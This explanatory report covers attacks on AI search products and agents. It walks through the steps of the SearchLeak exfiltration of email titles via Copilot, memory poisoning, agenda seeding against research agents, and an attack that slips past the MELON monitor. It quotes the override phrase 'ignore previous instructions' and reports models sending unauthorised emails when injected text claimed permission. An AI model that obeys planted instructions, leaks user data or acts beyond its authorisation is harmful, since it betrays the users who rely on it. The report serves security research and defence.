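### Private data on a live product: SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which answers questions using an employee's mail, calendar and work files, had all three features in June 2026. *SearchLeak* (2026), a 15 June account by the security company Varonis, describes how one click on a link could send an email's title to an attacker.

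1. The attacker sends the employee a link to Microsoft's genuine search page. Where the link would normally contain a search query, the attacker has written instructions.
2. The employee clicks the link. Copilot treats the text as the employee's own request, searches the mailbox and takes the title of an email.
3. Copilot writes an answer that includes an image, with the title inside the image's web address.
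4. The browser requests the image while Copilot is still writing. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such code into harmless text, but it acted only once the answer was complete.
5. Microsoft's page allows the browser to load images only from approved sites, which include Bing. Bing's image search fetches any picture whose address it receives, so the attacker has Copilot write an address that goes through Bing.
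6. Bing's server contacts the attacker's server to fetch the picture. The attacker finds the title of the email in the server's log.

The employee did not have to do anything after the first click. They might have seen Copilot working and then a strange answer, but by then the email's title had already leaked. Ordinary advice about suspicious links would have helped little, because the link led to a real Microsoft address. An email's title alone can be valuable, since many services put login codes there. Varonis adds that the same method could have reached meeting notes, salary information and any other file the employee could open.

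Only the first step depended on a feature specific to AI. The badly timed safeguard and the request through Bing were kinds of error that web developers had known about for years. According to Varonis, the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. SearchLeak's instructions came in a link rather than in a page or file that Copilot read, so it was not strictly an indirect prompt injection. But if a hostile email or document had caused Copilot to write the same image, the data could have left by the same route.

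Microsoft repaired the problem before Varonis published its account. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice from 4 June, says that nobody had exploited the vulnerability, that the company had fully dealt with it, and that customers did not need to act. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so the company could change it for everyone at once.

Microsoft rated the problem "critical", its highest level, but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, which counts as medium. The score reflects that the attack needed a click and exposed data without changing or deleting any. Microsoft's notice contains only a one-sentence technical description. Without Varonis' report, customers would not have known how the attack worked or which of their data it could have reached.

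### Changing what the product remembers

Some assistants save notes about a user, such as their job or preferred language, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. An attacker who gets an instruction into these notes can influence answers to ordinary questions long after the user has closed the malicious page, even when no malicious page is among the sources.

The link that Tenable described could give ChatGPT a lasting instruction. Tenable's example contained an instruction about how ChatGPT should answer from then on and a request to save it. The user only had to click once, without asking for a summary or visiting the attacker's website. An instruction in a page can have the same effect if the model follows it and can save notes. Rall and colleagues cite a February 2025 news report about a prompt injection that corrupted the long-term memory of Google's Gemini.

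LayerX, a company that sells browser security, describes another route. A user who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page, which makes the browser send ChatGPT a request that changes its saved memory. ChatGPT accepts the request because the user is logged in. LayerX claims that the altered memory could later lead to the attacker's code running and to control of the user's account or browser. That would take several further steps, such as the user running code that ChatGPT wrote under the influence of the altered memory. Changing the memory is simpler, and would be harmful by itself if it made ChatGPT favour a fraudulent insurer whenever the user asked about travel.

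A poisoned memory also makes an attack harder to investigate. A provider examining a bad answer would normally look at the pages retrieved for that query, but all of them could be genuine. It would need to know when each note was saved and what the product was reading at the time.

### Acting for the user

Providers of products that click, buy or change settings often ask the user to approve important steps. This helps only if the user understands what they are approving, but they may be relying on the assistant's own description of the step.

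The Hacker News describes an attack called WebPromptTrap that exploited this weakness in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in AI agent. The attacker hid instructions in an article that looked legitimate. When the user asked for a summary, the hidden instructions influenced it so that it led the user to approve an authorisation step, which gives software permission to use an account. The developers fixed the problem in version 0.32.0.

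The damage can extend beyond the browser. In the same article, The Hacker News mentions two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, that could let an attacker use a prompt injection to take control of the computer running the agent. A search provider that builds on such a toolkit inherits these weaknesses, even if its product appears only to look things up.

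### Steering a search with many steps

A deep research agent answers a broad question by running many searches and writing a long report with citations. It divides the question into smaller ones, reads some pages and uses what it learns to decide what to search for next. A planted page can therefore influence which other pages the agent reads and what it writes in its report.

Reading more pages also increases the chance of encountering a hostile one. If one page in a thousand were hostile, an answer based on eight pages would draw on at least one hostile page 0.8% of the time, and a report based on 200 pages would do so 18% of the time.

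Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences. Only about a quarter dealt with how agents plan their searches, and none tested a poisoning attack on a commercial product from start to finish. In one study they describe, researchers changed about 13 words on a single user-editable page that agents often retrieved. Agents then retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of their research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. The page already ranked well, so the attacker did not have to build a new site and get it to rank.

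The researchers then tested their own attack, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a standard for comparing products and publishes material about it, without giving the agent any instruction. This creates a new data void, which the attacker fills before anyone else can. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of ski insurance, and the attacker has planted a page claiming that specialists now judge policies by a made-up "alpine evacuation score". An agent that adopts this standard will search for each insurer's score. Only the attacker's pages contain any scores, and the attacker's insurer has the best one.

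Across 3,520 runs in an offline test environment, agenda seeding made the attacker's product the first choice in 16% to 28% of reports. With the same budget, prompt injection and generative engine optimisation had almost no effect. Software that looks for planted instructions did not stop agenda seeding, because it does not use any. The test did not involve live search engines, where the attacker's pages would also have to compete with other web pages.

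These results are consistent with ChatGPhish, in which a planted instruction worked on a product with hundreds of millions of users, because the two attacks had different aims. Permiso needed ChatGPT to add a few lines to a summary of a page the user had already chosen, and those lines did not contradict the rest of the answer. Changing the winner of a comparison means overcoming evidence from many other pages. An attacker who wants to influence a recommendation may therefore do better with false evidence, but stealing data or planting a link still requires the model to carry out an instruction.

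Deep research agents can also expose data through the searches they run. Luo, Chen and colleagues point out that the search provider, and sometimes others on the network, can see every query an agent sends. An agent that has read a confidential plan to buy a company may put the company's name into its next search, even if no attacker has given it any instructions.

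## How often does this happen, and who has been harmed?

Two studies of malicious websites in generative search reported very different figures. Luo and colleagues found at least one malicious site in 47% of responses. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, classified about 0.35% of the domains in their search results as malicious. The figures can both be right because the first is a share of responses and the second a share of domains. More importantly, Luo and colleagues chose queries that matched known malicious sites, while Zhang and colleagues mostly used popular searches.

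### When a malicious site matches the query

Luo and colleagues started with about 24,000 web addresses that three security services had listed as harmful in 2024. They discarded dead sites and had GPT-4o turn each remaining site's title, headings and metadata into five keywords, such as "MetaMask, crypto wallet, blockchain apps, gateway, recovery mode". After checking the sites by hand, they picked 100 at random and submitted each site's keywords to seven products, which gave 700 responses.

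The 47% figure includes responses that would do little damage. In about 14% of responses, the malicious site appeared only in the list of sources, which most users never open. The researchers report that 34% of responses cited harmful content directly, but some of these warned about the site or identified the legitimate one. Based on their counts for each product, 24% of responses cited a malicious site without any warning.

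Luo and colleagues conclude that full questions are generally safer than keywords, but using full questions hardly changed the total number of unwarned citations across all seven products, which went from 169 to 165. The number per 100 queries fell from 12 to 5 on ChatGPT Search, but rose from 32 to 40 on Kimi and from 10 to 18 on Doubao, two Chinese products.

Entering a site's address as the query was riskier. The researchers took links that Grok had retrieved but left out of its answers, and submitted each address on its own. Grok cited 48 of the 49 sites that it did not refuse to open, 40 of them without a warning. Someone who pastes a suspicious link into a chatbot to find out what it is may therefore get a summary of the scammer's own claims. Asking whether the site is safe might produce a better answer, but the researchers did not test that.

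They also tested whether a copy could displace an original. They built a website about an invented subject and, about three weeks later, a second site that imitated it. On the imitation, they wrote that it was the official website and that readers should not trust the first one. They then asked Perplexity about the subject using eight different model settings, and each time it treated the imitation as genuine and warned about the original. The subject was a data void, so no other website had information showing which of the two was real.

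### When people search for ordinary things

Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries through six generative products and through ordinary Google and Bing. The queries came from topics trending in the United States on Google and X in July and August 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and a set of controversial questions. They then checked every cited domain with VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of 97 security vendors, and counted a domain as malicious if at least two vendors had flagged it. Of the 125,555 domains, 439 met this criterion.

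The table compares the two studies. The middle column gives the number of responses that cited a malicious site without a warning, out of 100 keyword queries that matched such a site. The right-hand column gives the share of each product's cited domains that were malicious for Zhang and colleagues' queries.

| Product | Unwarned citations per 100 matching queries | Malicious share of cited domains |
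|---|---|---|
| Grok | 41 | 0.34% |
| TextCortex | 34 | not tested |
| Kimi | 32 | not tested |
| Perplexity | 26 | 0.23% |
| Copilot | 14 | 0.34% |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 0.32% |
| Doubao | 10 | not tested |
| Gemini | not tested | 0.26% |
| Google AI Mode | not tested | 0.25% |
| Ordinary Bing | not tested | 0.42% |
| Ordinary Google | not tested | 0.23% |

A product can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Perplexity had the lowest share of malicious domains among the generative products, but with matching queries it cited malicious sites without a warning twice as often as ChatGPT. Luo and colleagues' data on links help explain why. ChatGPT Search retrieved about three risky links per query but used only 13.2% of them in its answers, while Perplexity used 70.7% of the risky links it retrieved, so its users relied mainly on its search step to keep malicious sites out. Both products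 have changed since late 2024, so these figures are better evidence of how the two measures differ than of which product is safer today.

In the right-hand column, all six generative products fell between ordinary Google and ordinary Bing, or level with Google. This is little evidence that generative search cites a larger proportion of malicious sites than a list of links does. But the generative products did no better than a list of links, though they might be expected to, since they have already chosen a few sources for the user.

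A single malicious site may also reach users of several products. Zhang and colleagues compared the malicious domains that different search engines returned for the same query. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets), 85% of engine pairs had an average overlap above 0.5. More than half of the queries that returned a malicious domain were about entertainment, society, finance or sport, which are not obviously dangerous topics.

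### From domains to answers

A user would want to know what share of answers contain a malicious source. Suppose an answer has eight citations, the median for Google's overviews, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of being malicious. The share of answers with at least one malicious citation is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^8 \approx 2.4\%$$

The generative products in Zhang and colleagues' study cited an average of 4.3 pages per response, which would reduce the share of responses containing a malicious link to 1.3%. Ordinary search returned about ten links per results page, so at Google's rate of 0.23% per link, about 2.3% of results pages would contain a malicious one. On this calculation, generative search exposes users to fewer malicious links because it displays fewer links.

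The share of cited domains that are malicious is only a rough guide to the share of citations that are malicious. Wikipedia counts as one domain even if a product cites it thousands of times, and so does a phishing site cited once. Popular and mostly harmless sites receive a large share of citations, so the chance that any given citation is malicious is probably below 0.3%.

Malicious citations are also unlikely to be independent. A query that returns one scam site tends to return others, so the same number of bad citations appears in fewer answers. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1.56 malicious domains per response for Gemini, apparently counting only responses that had at least one. At that rate, eight citations at 0.3% each would put a malicious source in about 1.5% of answers, rather than the 2.4% expected if citations were independent.

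Both errors make the estimate too high, but an incomplete list of malicious sites makes it too low. VirusTotal can flag a domain only after security vendors have noticed it, and those vendors look for phishing and malware, so the site of a fake consumer group that recommends an overpriced insurer would probably count as harmless.

### Instructions planted on the public web

Malicious domains are a poor measure of indirect prompt injection because anyone can put an instruction on an otherwise respectable page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scanned 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches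 in groups of similar cases and kept only text meant to instruct a machine.

They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. If a deep research agent read 200 random pages from this archive for each report, it would encounter an injection in about 0.16% of reports. Agents do not pick pages at random, but the calculation shows how rare injections are on the public web as a whole. Injections were also less common on the most popular sites.

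Website operators placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, for visiting machines to read. Another 18% were in content that others had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and similar posts.

Khodayari and colleagues then found more examples using two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

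| Purpose of the instruction | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secret information | 13 |

The most common instruction was to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify this as offensive, but a site owner may use it as a joke or to spoil the data of companies that copy the site. A user who asked for a summary would get an obviously useless answer and lose only time. Some of the disruptive instructions were more dangerous, including 157 intended to run commands, such as one to delete a database.

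Promotional instructions, the most relevant to search, made up about 10% of the total. They were requests for positive reviews or demands that the model cite a page as the authoritative source. One website accounted for almost all of the 542 demands for citation. Of the 13 attempts to obtain information, nine targeted the provider's standing instructions and four targeted other secrets.

To see how often such instructions work, the researchers gave 100 of them to 13 models, each time asking for a summary of the page. Models that received the page as plain text followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of attempts, and small models in 8.0%. The rate fell to 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, which can show that the text is invisible to human readers. However, long HTML pages also caused many models to fail before producing a usable answer. Commercial models such as GPT followed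 the instruction in 5 of 800 attempts. Most of the instructions were crude, so the results are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed by testing many wordings against one product.

Google searched monthly snapshots of the same archive, each containing two to three billion pages. Its researchers looked for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, promotion, and guidance from site owners meant to improve summaries. A few instructions were designed to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

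Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or several thousand. It also compared only two points three months apart, which is too short a period to establish a lasting trend. Many injections do persist, though. Khodayari and colleagues found older copies of most of the pages they studied in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

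Both teams used Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. It would also miss instructions that a site shows only to particular AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues could not detect instructions in images, and their list of phrases would miss unusual wording and many other languages. For this reason, they describe their count as a lower bound.

A malicious instruction on a web page harms nobody until a product retrieves it. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that ordinary queries rarely retrieve injections not optimised for search. Their attack adds separate text solely to get the page retrieved. The number of injections on the web therefore overstates how many of them users encounter today, but an attacker who can get a page retrieved needs only one.

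### Reported losses

Most public evidence of actual victims comes from individual cases. ChatGPhish and SearchLeak were demonstrations by security researchers, and Microsoft says nobody exploited SearchLeak.

False support numbers are the simplest documented harm. In August 2025, The Washington Post reported that a man had searched Google for the customer service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean. The AI Overview showed him a scammer's number, and he gave his card details to the person who answered. This is the same kind of fraud as the false insurance claims number described earlier.

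Scammers were planting false support numbers in ordinary search results before AI Overviews existed, so the man might have found the same number without one. But a list of links would have shown him which site published the number, probably near a link to the cruise line's own website. Nobody has published a comparison of the two, so it isn't known how many more people call scammers because an overview leaves this out.

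According to Luo and colleagues, the developer who lost about $2,500 had used code from ChatGPT Search that sent him to a fake website for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. He submitted his private key there, and the thief emptied his account within 30 minutes. An ordinary search might also have listed the fake website, but ChatGPT Search did more than repeat a source, because it wrote the website's address into a program for him to run. The evidence is a thread on social media, and Luo and colleagues do not mention any independent investigation.

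### The football player who wasn't

A US criminal case involves far more money, though the role of AI in it is less clear. In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Jamie Chan, 18, with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the FBI's allegations that Love met women through dating apps and posed as an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, or as a rich property developer. Chan allegedly posed as his financial adviser, and the two men allegedly persuaded the women to put money into investments that did not exist.

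These are allegations, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon (2026) notes that defendants are presumed innocent. According to CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted*, Love has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and his trial is due to begin on 15 December.

Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. Investigators wrote in a court document that "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player", which they blamed on his false social media profiles. REVOLT's *The unbelievable lengths Daejon Love allegedly went to convince people* reports that the Los Angeles Times reviewed an Instagram story in which Love displayed an AI overview describing him as a 49ers receiver. He told his viewers, "That's not me, that's Google." His post is weak evidence on its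 own, since prosecutors accuse him of faking bank balances and editing videos, but it is consistent with what the investigators wrote.

The quoted passage from the court document does not establish that Love set out to manipulate Google's AI, although the word "poisoned" in the headline of Harrison Dupré's article suggests that he did. He could have created the profiles only to deceive people, with the false overview as a side effect that he later used. His intent makes little difference for a provider, because in either case the model repeated a man's claims about himself as if they were established facts.

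The harm the overview added is much harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that the government dates the alleged scheme to February 2022, months before ChatGPT's release and more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews. REVOLT lists many other props, including custom football helmets, prop money, purchased followers and an app that displayed false bank balances. One fake account showed more than $30 million. Investigators say three videos from Love's online storage were shared about 185 times, including with alleged victims.

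Ordinary search could have misled the women too. A search for Love's name might have returned his Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn profiles, all of which described him as a player. But the women could have recognised the profiles as his own, and a list of links might have led a doubtful reader to the team's roster. The overview presented his claim as Google's own statement. This could have done real damage because the women saw it while they were checking his story, when they might still have kept their money.

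None of these accounts states how many of the 26 women saw an AI answer, whether they saw it before paying, or whether it changed their minds. The investigators mention search engines and AI together, without separating their effects. The case is good evidence that false profiles can produce a false AI answer and that someone can use that answer to gain trust, but it gives no basis for attributing any particular part of the $1.3 million to generative search.

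### Harm that nobody has counted

Many victims will never connect their loss with a search product. Someone who calls a false phone number may report the fraud to a bank, which records it as card fraud and has no reason to ask where the customer found the number. Someone who buys a poor insurance policy because of a manipulated recommendation may not realise anything went wrong. Victims of data theft may see no sign of it.

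The web surveys miss other attacks because of how they were designed. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the citations that users could see, so they would not have counted a page that influenced an answer without being cited. Searches of public web pages also cannot find instructions in private emails and shared documents, which assistants with access to a user's data read.

Sampling more queries would help only with harms that are fairly common. Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries on six generative products and collected roughly 336,000 responses. If one response in a million led to a fraud, a sample of that size would probably contain no cases. Yet if each of the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews read one overview a month, the same rate would produce 2,500 victims a month.

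Providers are in a better position to count how many people saw a false number or scam site, because they can keep records of which pages their products retrieved for which queries and check those records once the problem comes to light. No provider has published such a count for the cases described here.

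## How well do the defences work?

A provider can try to stop an attack at each step between the index and the finished answer. Many defences do well against the attacks their developers had in mind. Fewer researchers have tested them against attackers who study the defence first, and the defences mostly did badly in those tests.

### Spam rules and blocked sources

A search engine can first stop a hostile page before any query, when it decides which pages to index and how high to rank them. By late May 2026, Google had extended its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, reports that the change followed a BBC investigation into misleading pages that influenced AI Overviews and chatbots. The rule applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to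 Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies already prohibited several techniques that attackers use on generative search, including cloaking, white text on a white background, and spreading mass-produced content over several sites to hide its scale. In June, Google began a spam update under the extended policies. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that Google has not said how it will enforce the part about AI answers.

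These penalties work better against a fake review site than against a planted comment. Google can remove the fake site with little downside, but it can hardly demote Reddit because of one post. A separate Google rule deals with outsiders who publish on a respected site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but it exempts forums and comment sections. The general ban on manipulation still covers the comment, but to enforce it Google would have to find that particular comment.

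*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), the Cornell Tech paper that reports the 13-word experiment described earlier, shows why that is difficult. The attacker's product appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports, and in 38% to 51% of those where the search had returned the edited page. One planted sentence recommended an invented Mexican restaurant in a Reddit thread about food in Austin, and nothing in its wording distinguishes it from an honest tip.

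Moderators who know the subject have a better chance of noticing an attack. After the research became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed their practices. But moderation can fail. On the Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade.

A provider could instead exclude user-generated pages altogether. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this on Co-STORM, an open-source research agent, by blocking eight platforms for 176 questions. This stops attacks that rely on those platforms. The agent read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it did not look for replacements. Another language model graded the reports, and the average grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

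The researchers warn that such grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, so they would hardly change if the answers lost first-hand experience. How much users would lose is therefore unknown. Only 3 of 748 citations (0.4%) in OpenAI's Deep Research were to user-generated pages, compared with 12.1% in Gemini's version, which suggests that a commercial product can largely do without them. An attacker could still publish on a new domain or break into a company's website, neither of which the blocklist would cover.

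### Filtering what the model reads

After retrieving pages, the provider can withhold suspicious ones from the model. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for pages that contain planted instructions. It scores each page by combining its relevance to the query, its resemblance to search spam, and how much its text looks like an instruction. The filter skips pages that score above a threshold and passes the ten highest-ranked remaining pages to the model.

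The researchers tested the filter on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts with four kinds of hostile page added, such as near-copies of genuine abstracts with an instruction at the end. With a standard keyword search, the hostile page reached the model in 94.1% of cases without the filter and 15.8% with it. Reductions were similar with two other search methods. On a clean copy of the collection, the filter barely changed the quality of the ranking.

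The filter's threshold was set to keep the false positive rate below 0.5% on an earlier set of queries, but the rate rose to between 0.59% and 0.65% on new queries to the same collection. The rise could be larger on the open web, where pages vary far more. The filter also missed many instructions that looked like ordinary questions. With one search method, it let through half of the pages containing instructions to judge a text's sentiment.

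Filtering out a hostile page prevents harm only if the model would have followed the page's instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested a filter against 104 attacks on two small models. The filter removed the hostile page in 83 cases, but neither model clearly followed any of the instructions even without the filter. The experiment therefore cannot show how many successful attacks the filter would prevent. The researchers also fixed the hostile pages in advance, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the filter.

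Content manipulation gives a filter less to look for, because the page contains no instruction. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, developed GEO Defender for pages that someone has rewritten to make a model more likely to cite them. Its first stage is a reranker, a small model that reorders the retrieved pages. The researchers trained it on sets of three pages: an original, a rewritten version of it, and another relevant page. They measured how the training changed the treatment of each page *d* for a query *q* as

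$$r(q,d)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d\mid q)}$$

where the two values of π are the page's share of the ranking score after and before training. A negative *r* means that the reranker has demoted the page. Training pushes *r* for the rewritten page below *r* for the two others. It also keeps the values for those two close together, so that the reranker does not succeed merely by promoting one favourite.

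In the second stage, the model that writes the answer receives written advice about which sources to rely on. Another model derives this advice from earlier successes and failures, so the provider does not have to retrain the main model. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, the average attack success rate fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the answers retained 94.12% of their use of harmless evidence.

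These results are strong, but they depend on what counts as an attack. The reranker learns to demote rewritten pages whether or not they contain anything false, so it might also demote an honest insurer's page if the insurer hired an editor to make its ski cover easier to find. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker rewrites only one page, whereas the most successful attacks in the SearchGEO experiments used several sites that supported each other.

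Withholding part of a source from a model can be simpler than judging the source. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, with a short description of the site and a list of links for AI systems. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 24 tasks with different versions of such files. When the model received a hostile file in full, it adopted the attacker's goal in 21 of the 24 tasks. When it received only the web addresses from the file, it did not clearly adopt the goal in any task, though the researchers could not resolve one case.

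With so few tasks, even a score of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. The researchers supplied the other evidence themselves, so the results do not show how often a live product would fetch such a file. Such fetches seem to be rare today. In a sample of websites that used one analytics service, 97% of those with the file received no recorded request for it in May 2026. The experiment still supports the easy precaution of taking only what the task requires from a source. The linked pages may be hostile too, so Qian and colleagues recommend deciding separately whether to open each external link.

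### Training the model

Once hostile text reaches the model, the provider depends on the model not to follow it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that training models to rank instructions by their source reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not eliminate it.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make other behaviour worse. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained in this way. Each model acted as an email assistant. The user asked only for a summary, but some emails claimed that the assistant already had permission to send a reply. The original model sent an unauthorised reply in 54.0% of these cases, and SecAlign did so in 88.2%.

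In a second test, the researchers gave both models about 4,300 emails containing human-written injections and asked them to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections, but the original flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. A provider that measured only obedience would have missed this difference. These results come from one pair of models, so they do not show that all such training has this effect.

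### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is separate software that examines a page, or the answer, and flags signs of an attack. Suppose it catches 90% of bad pages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one page in a thousand is bad, then 100,000 pages include 100 bad ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good pages. The share of its alarms that are correct is therefore

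$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 8\%$$

Catching every bad page would raise the share of warnings that are correct to only 9%, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of warnings far more than raising the detection rate does.

Planted instructions are rarer still. Khodayari and colleagues found them on eight pages per million in a public web archive. At that rate, only about one in 1,400 of the original detector's alarms would be correct. But attackers concentrate on particular queries. If an attacker had planted half the pages about a small insurer's claims phone number, 99% of the same detector's alarms on those pages would be correct.

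The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds to it. If many good sources exist, silently replacing one harmless page with another may make little difference to the user. But if the provider shows visible warnings and eleven out of twelve are wrong, people will learn to ignore them.

The 90% detection rate is also optimistic for attacks that read like ordinary text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed authority the user had not given. One detector gave the deceptive email a higher score than a harmless one 43% of the time, and the other did so 59% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The test was hard because the detectors saw only the email, which didn't show what the user had authorised.

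Some filters detect improbable wording, which works against the gibberish used in early attacks on product recommendations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried this on 300 planted snippets and 300 genuine ones. The planted text was more fluent than what real users had written, so a filter that removed awkward text would discard genuine comments first. They also estimated that asking a language model to judge every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls in the three agents they studied, but they did not estimate how accurate this check would be.

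### When the attacker knows the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. This can show that the defence is weak, but a good score is poor evidence that it is strong, because the developers may have designed or trained it with those attacks in mind, and attackers can write new ones after its release.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Each targeted either prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. The researchers used software that proposed an attack, ran it against the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

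The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model does not take it for instructions | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
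| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text for signs of an attack | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for signs of an attack | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. One attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful steps as ones the assistant had to take before completing the user's request. Repeating the request, as this defence does, did not help because the attack did not contradict it.

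An attacker who knows how a defence works can exploit its design, as happened with MELON. This defence runs the model twice, first with the user's request and then with a request to summarise what the model had read. If the same action appears in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew this wrote text telling the model to ignore the planted instructions whenever it was writing a summary. The harmful action then appeared only in the first run, so MELON did not flag it.

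The researchers had advantages that an outsider would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and their search for ways past the detectors used each detector's confidence score. Someone attacking a live search product usually sees only the answer, and may have to wait for a new page to be indexed. The success rates were also measured after repeated attempts to improve an attack, so they do not mean that nine out of ten first attempts would work.

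Even so, secrecy offers limited protection. The attack on MELON worked 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence. In a smaller comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Providers should still use detectors, because they stop crude attacks, and most of the instructions that researchers have found on the web are crude. But a good score on known attacks doesn't prove that a determined attacker will fail.

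### Checking the finished answer

The provider or someone else can also check an answer before the user reads it. Luo and colleagues built an agent that uses GPT-4o to look for signs of fraud in the answer, then passes the links to a detector that examines 16 features of each address and its page. They trained the detector on 5,000 phishing addresses and 5,000 legitimate ones. The agent keeps the original answer and adds warnings and safer alternatives.

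The test of the agent used ten queries that had made all seven of the search products studied cite a malicious site without a warning. The agent attached a warning to 58 of the 70 answers, or 83%. GPT-4o, with the same instructions but without the agent and its link detector, did so for only six. Users could still have followed the dangerous links in the answers that carried a warning.

The agent also flagged many harmless links. Luo and colleagues report that it misclassified 34.42% of benign addresses, but this is 368 out of all 1,069 addresses, including the malicious ones, so the true false positive rate must be higher. The exact rate cannot be calculated because the published counts are inconsistent, listing 138 risky addresses for Grok out of a total of 70. Every test answer contained a malicious site, but malicious links are much rarer in everyday use, where nearly all the warnings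 would be false.

The false alarms could create a further safety problem, because people who see many false warnings may ignore a correct one. The researchers are too generous in treating them as only the sign of a cautious filter. In one example, the detector flagged every link in an answer about where to download the messaging app LINE. The agent reported that the detector might be malfunctioning and recommended the Google and Apple app stores instead. This was good advice, but it depended on the model already having a safe alternative to suggest. It probably wouldn't have one if a user asked for a small insurer's claims phone number.

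A link detector also cannot verify a phone number, and comparing the number with the cited page does not help if an attacker planted that page. Qian and colleagues propose requiring independent confirmation for claims where an error could do serious harm. That would stop a single false page, but not three sites run by the same person unless the provider could discover the connection.

Looking for unusual answers does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that a manipulated report and a clean report on the same question were more alike than two clean reports on related questions, because the attack had changed only a small part of the text. A live product would also have no clean version for comparison.

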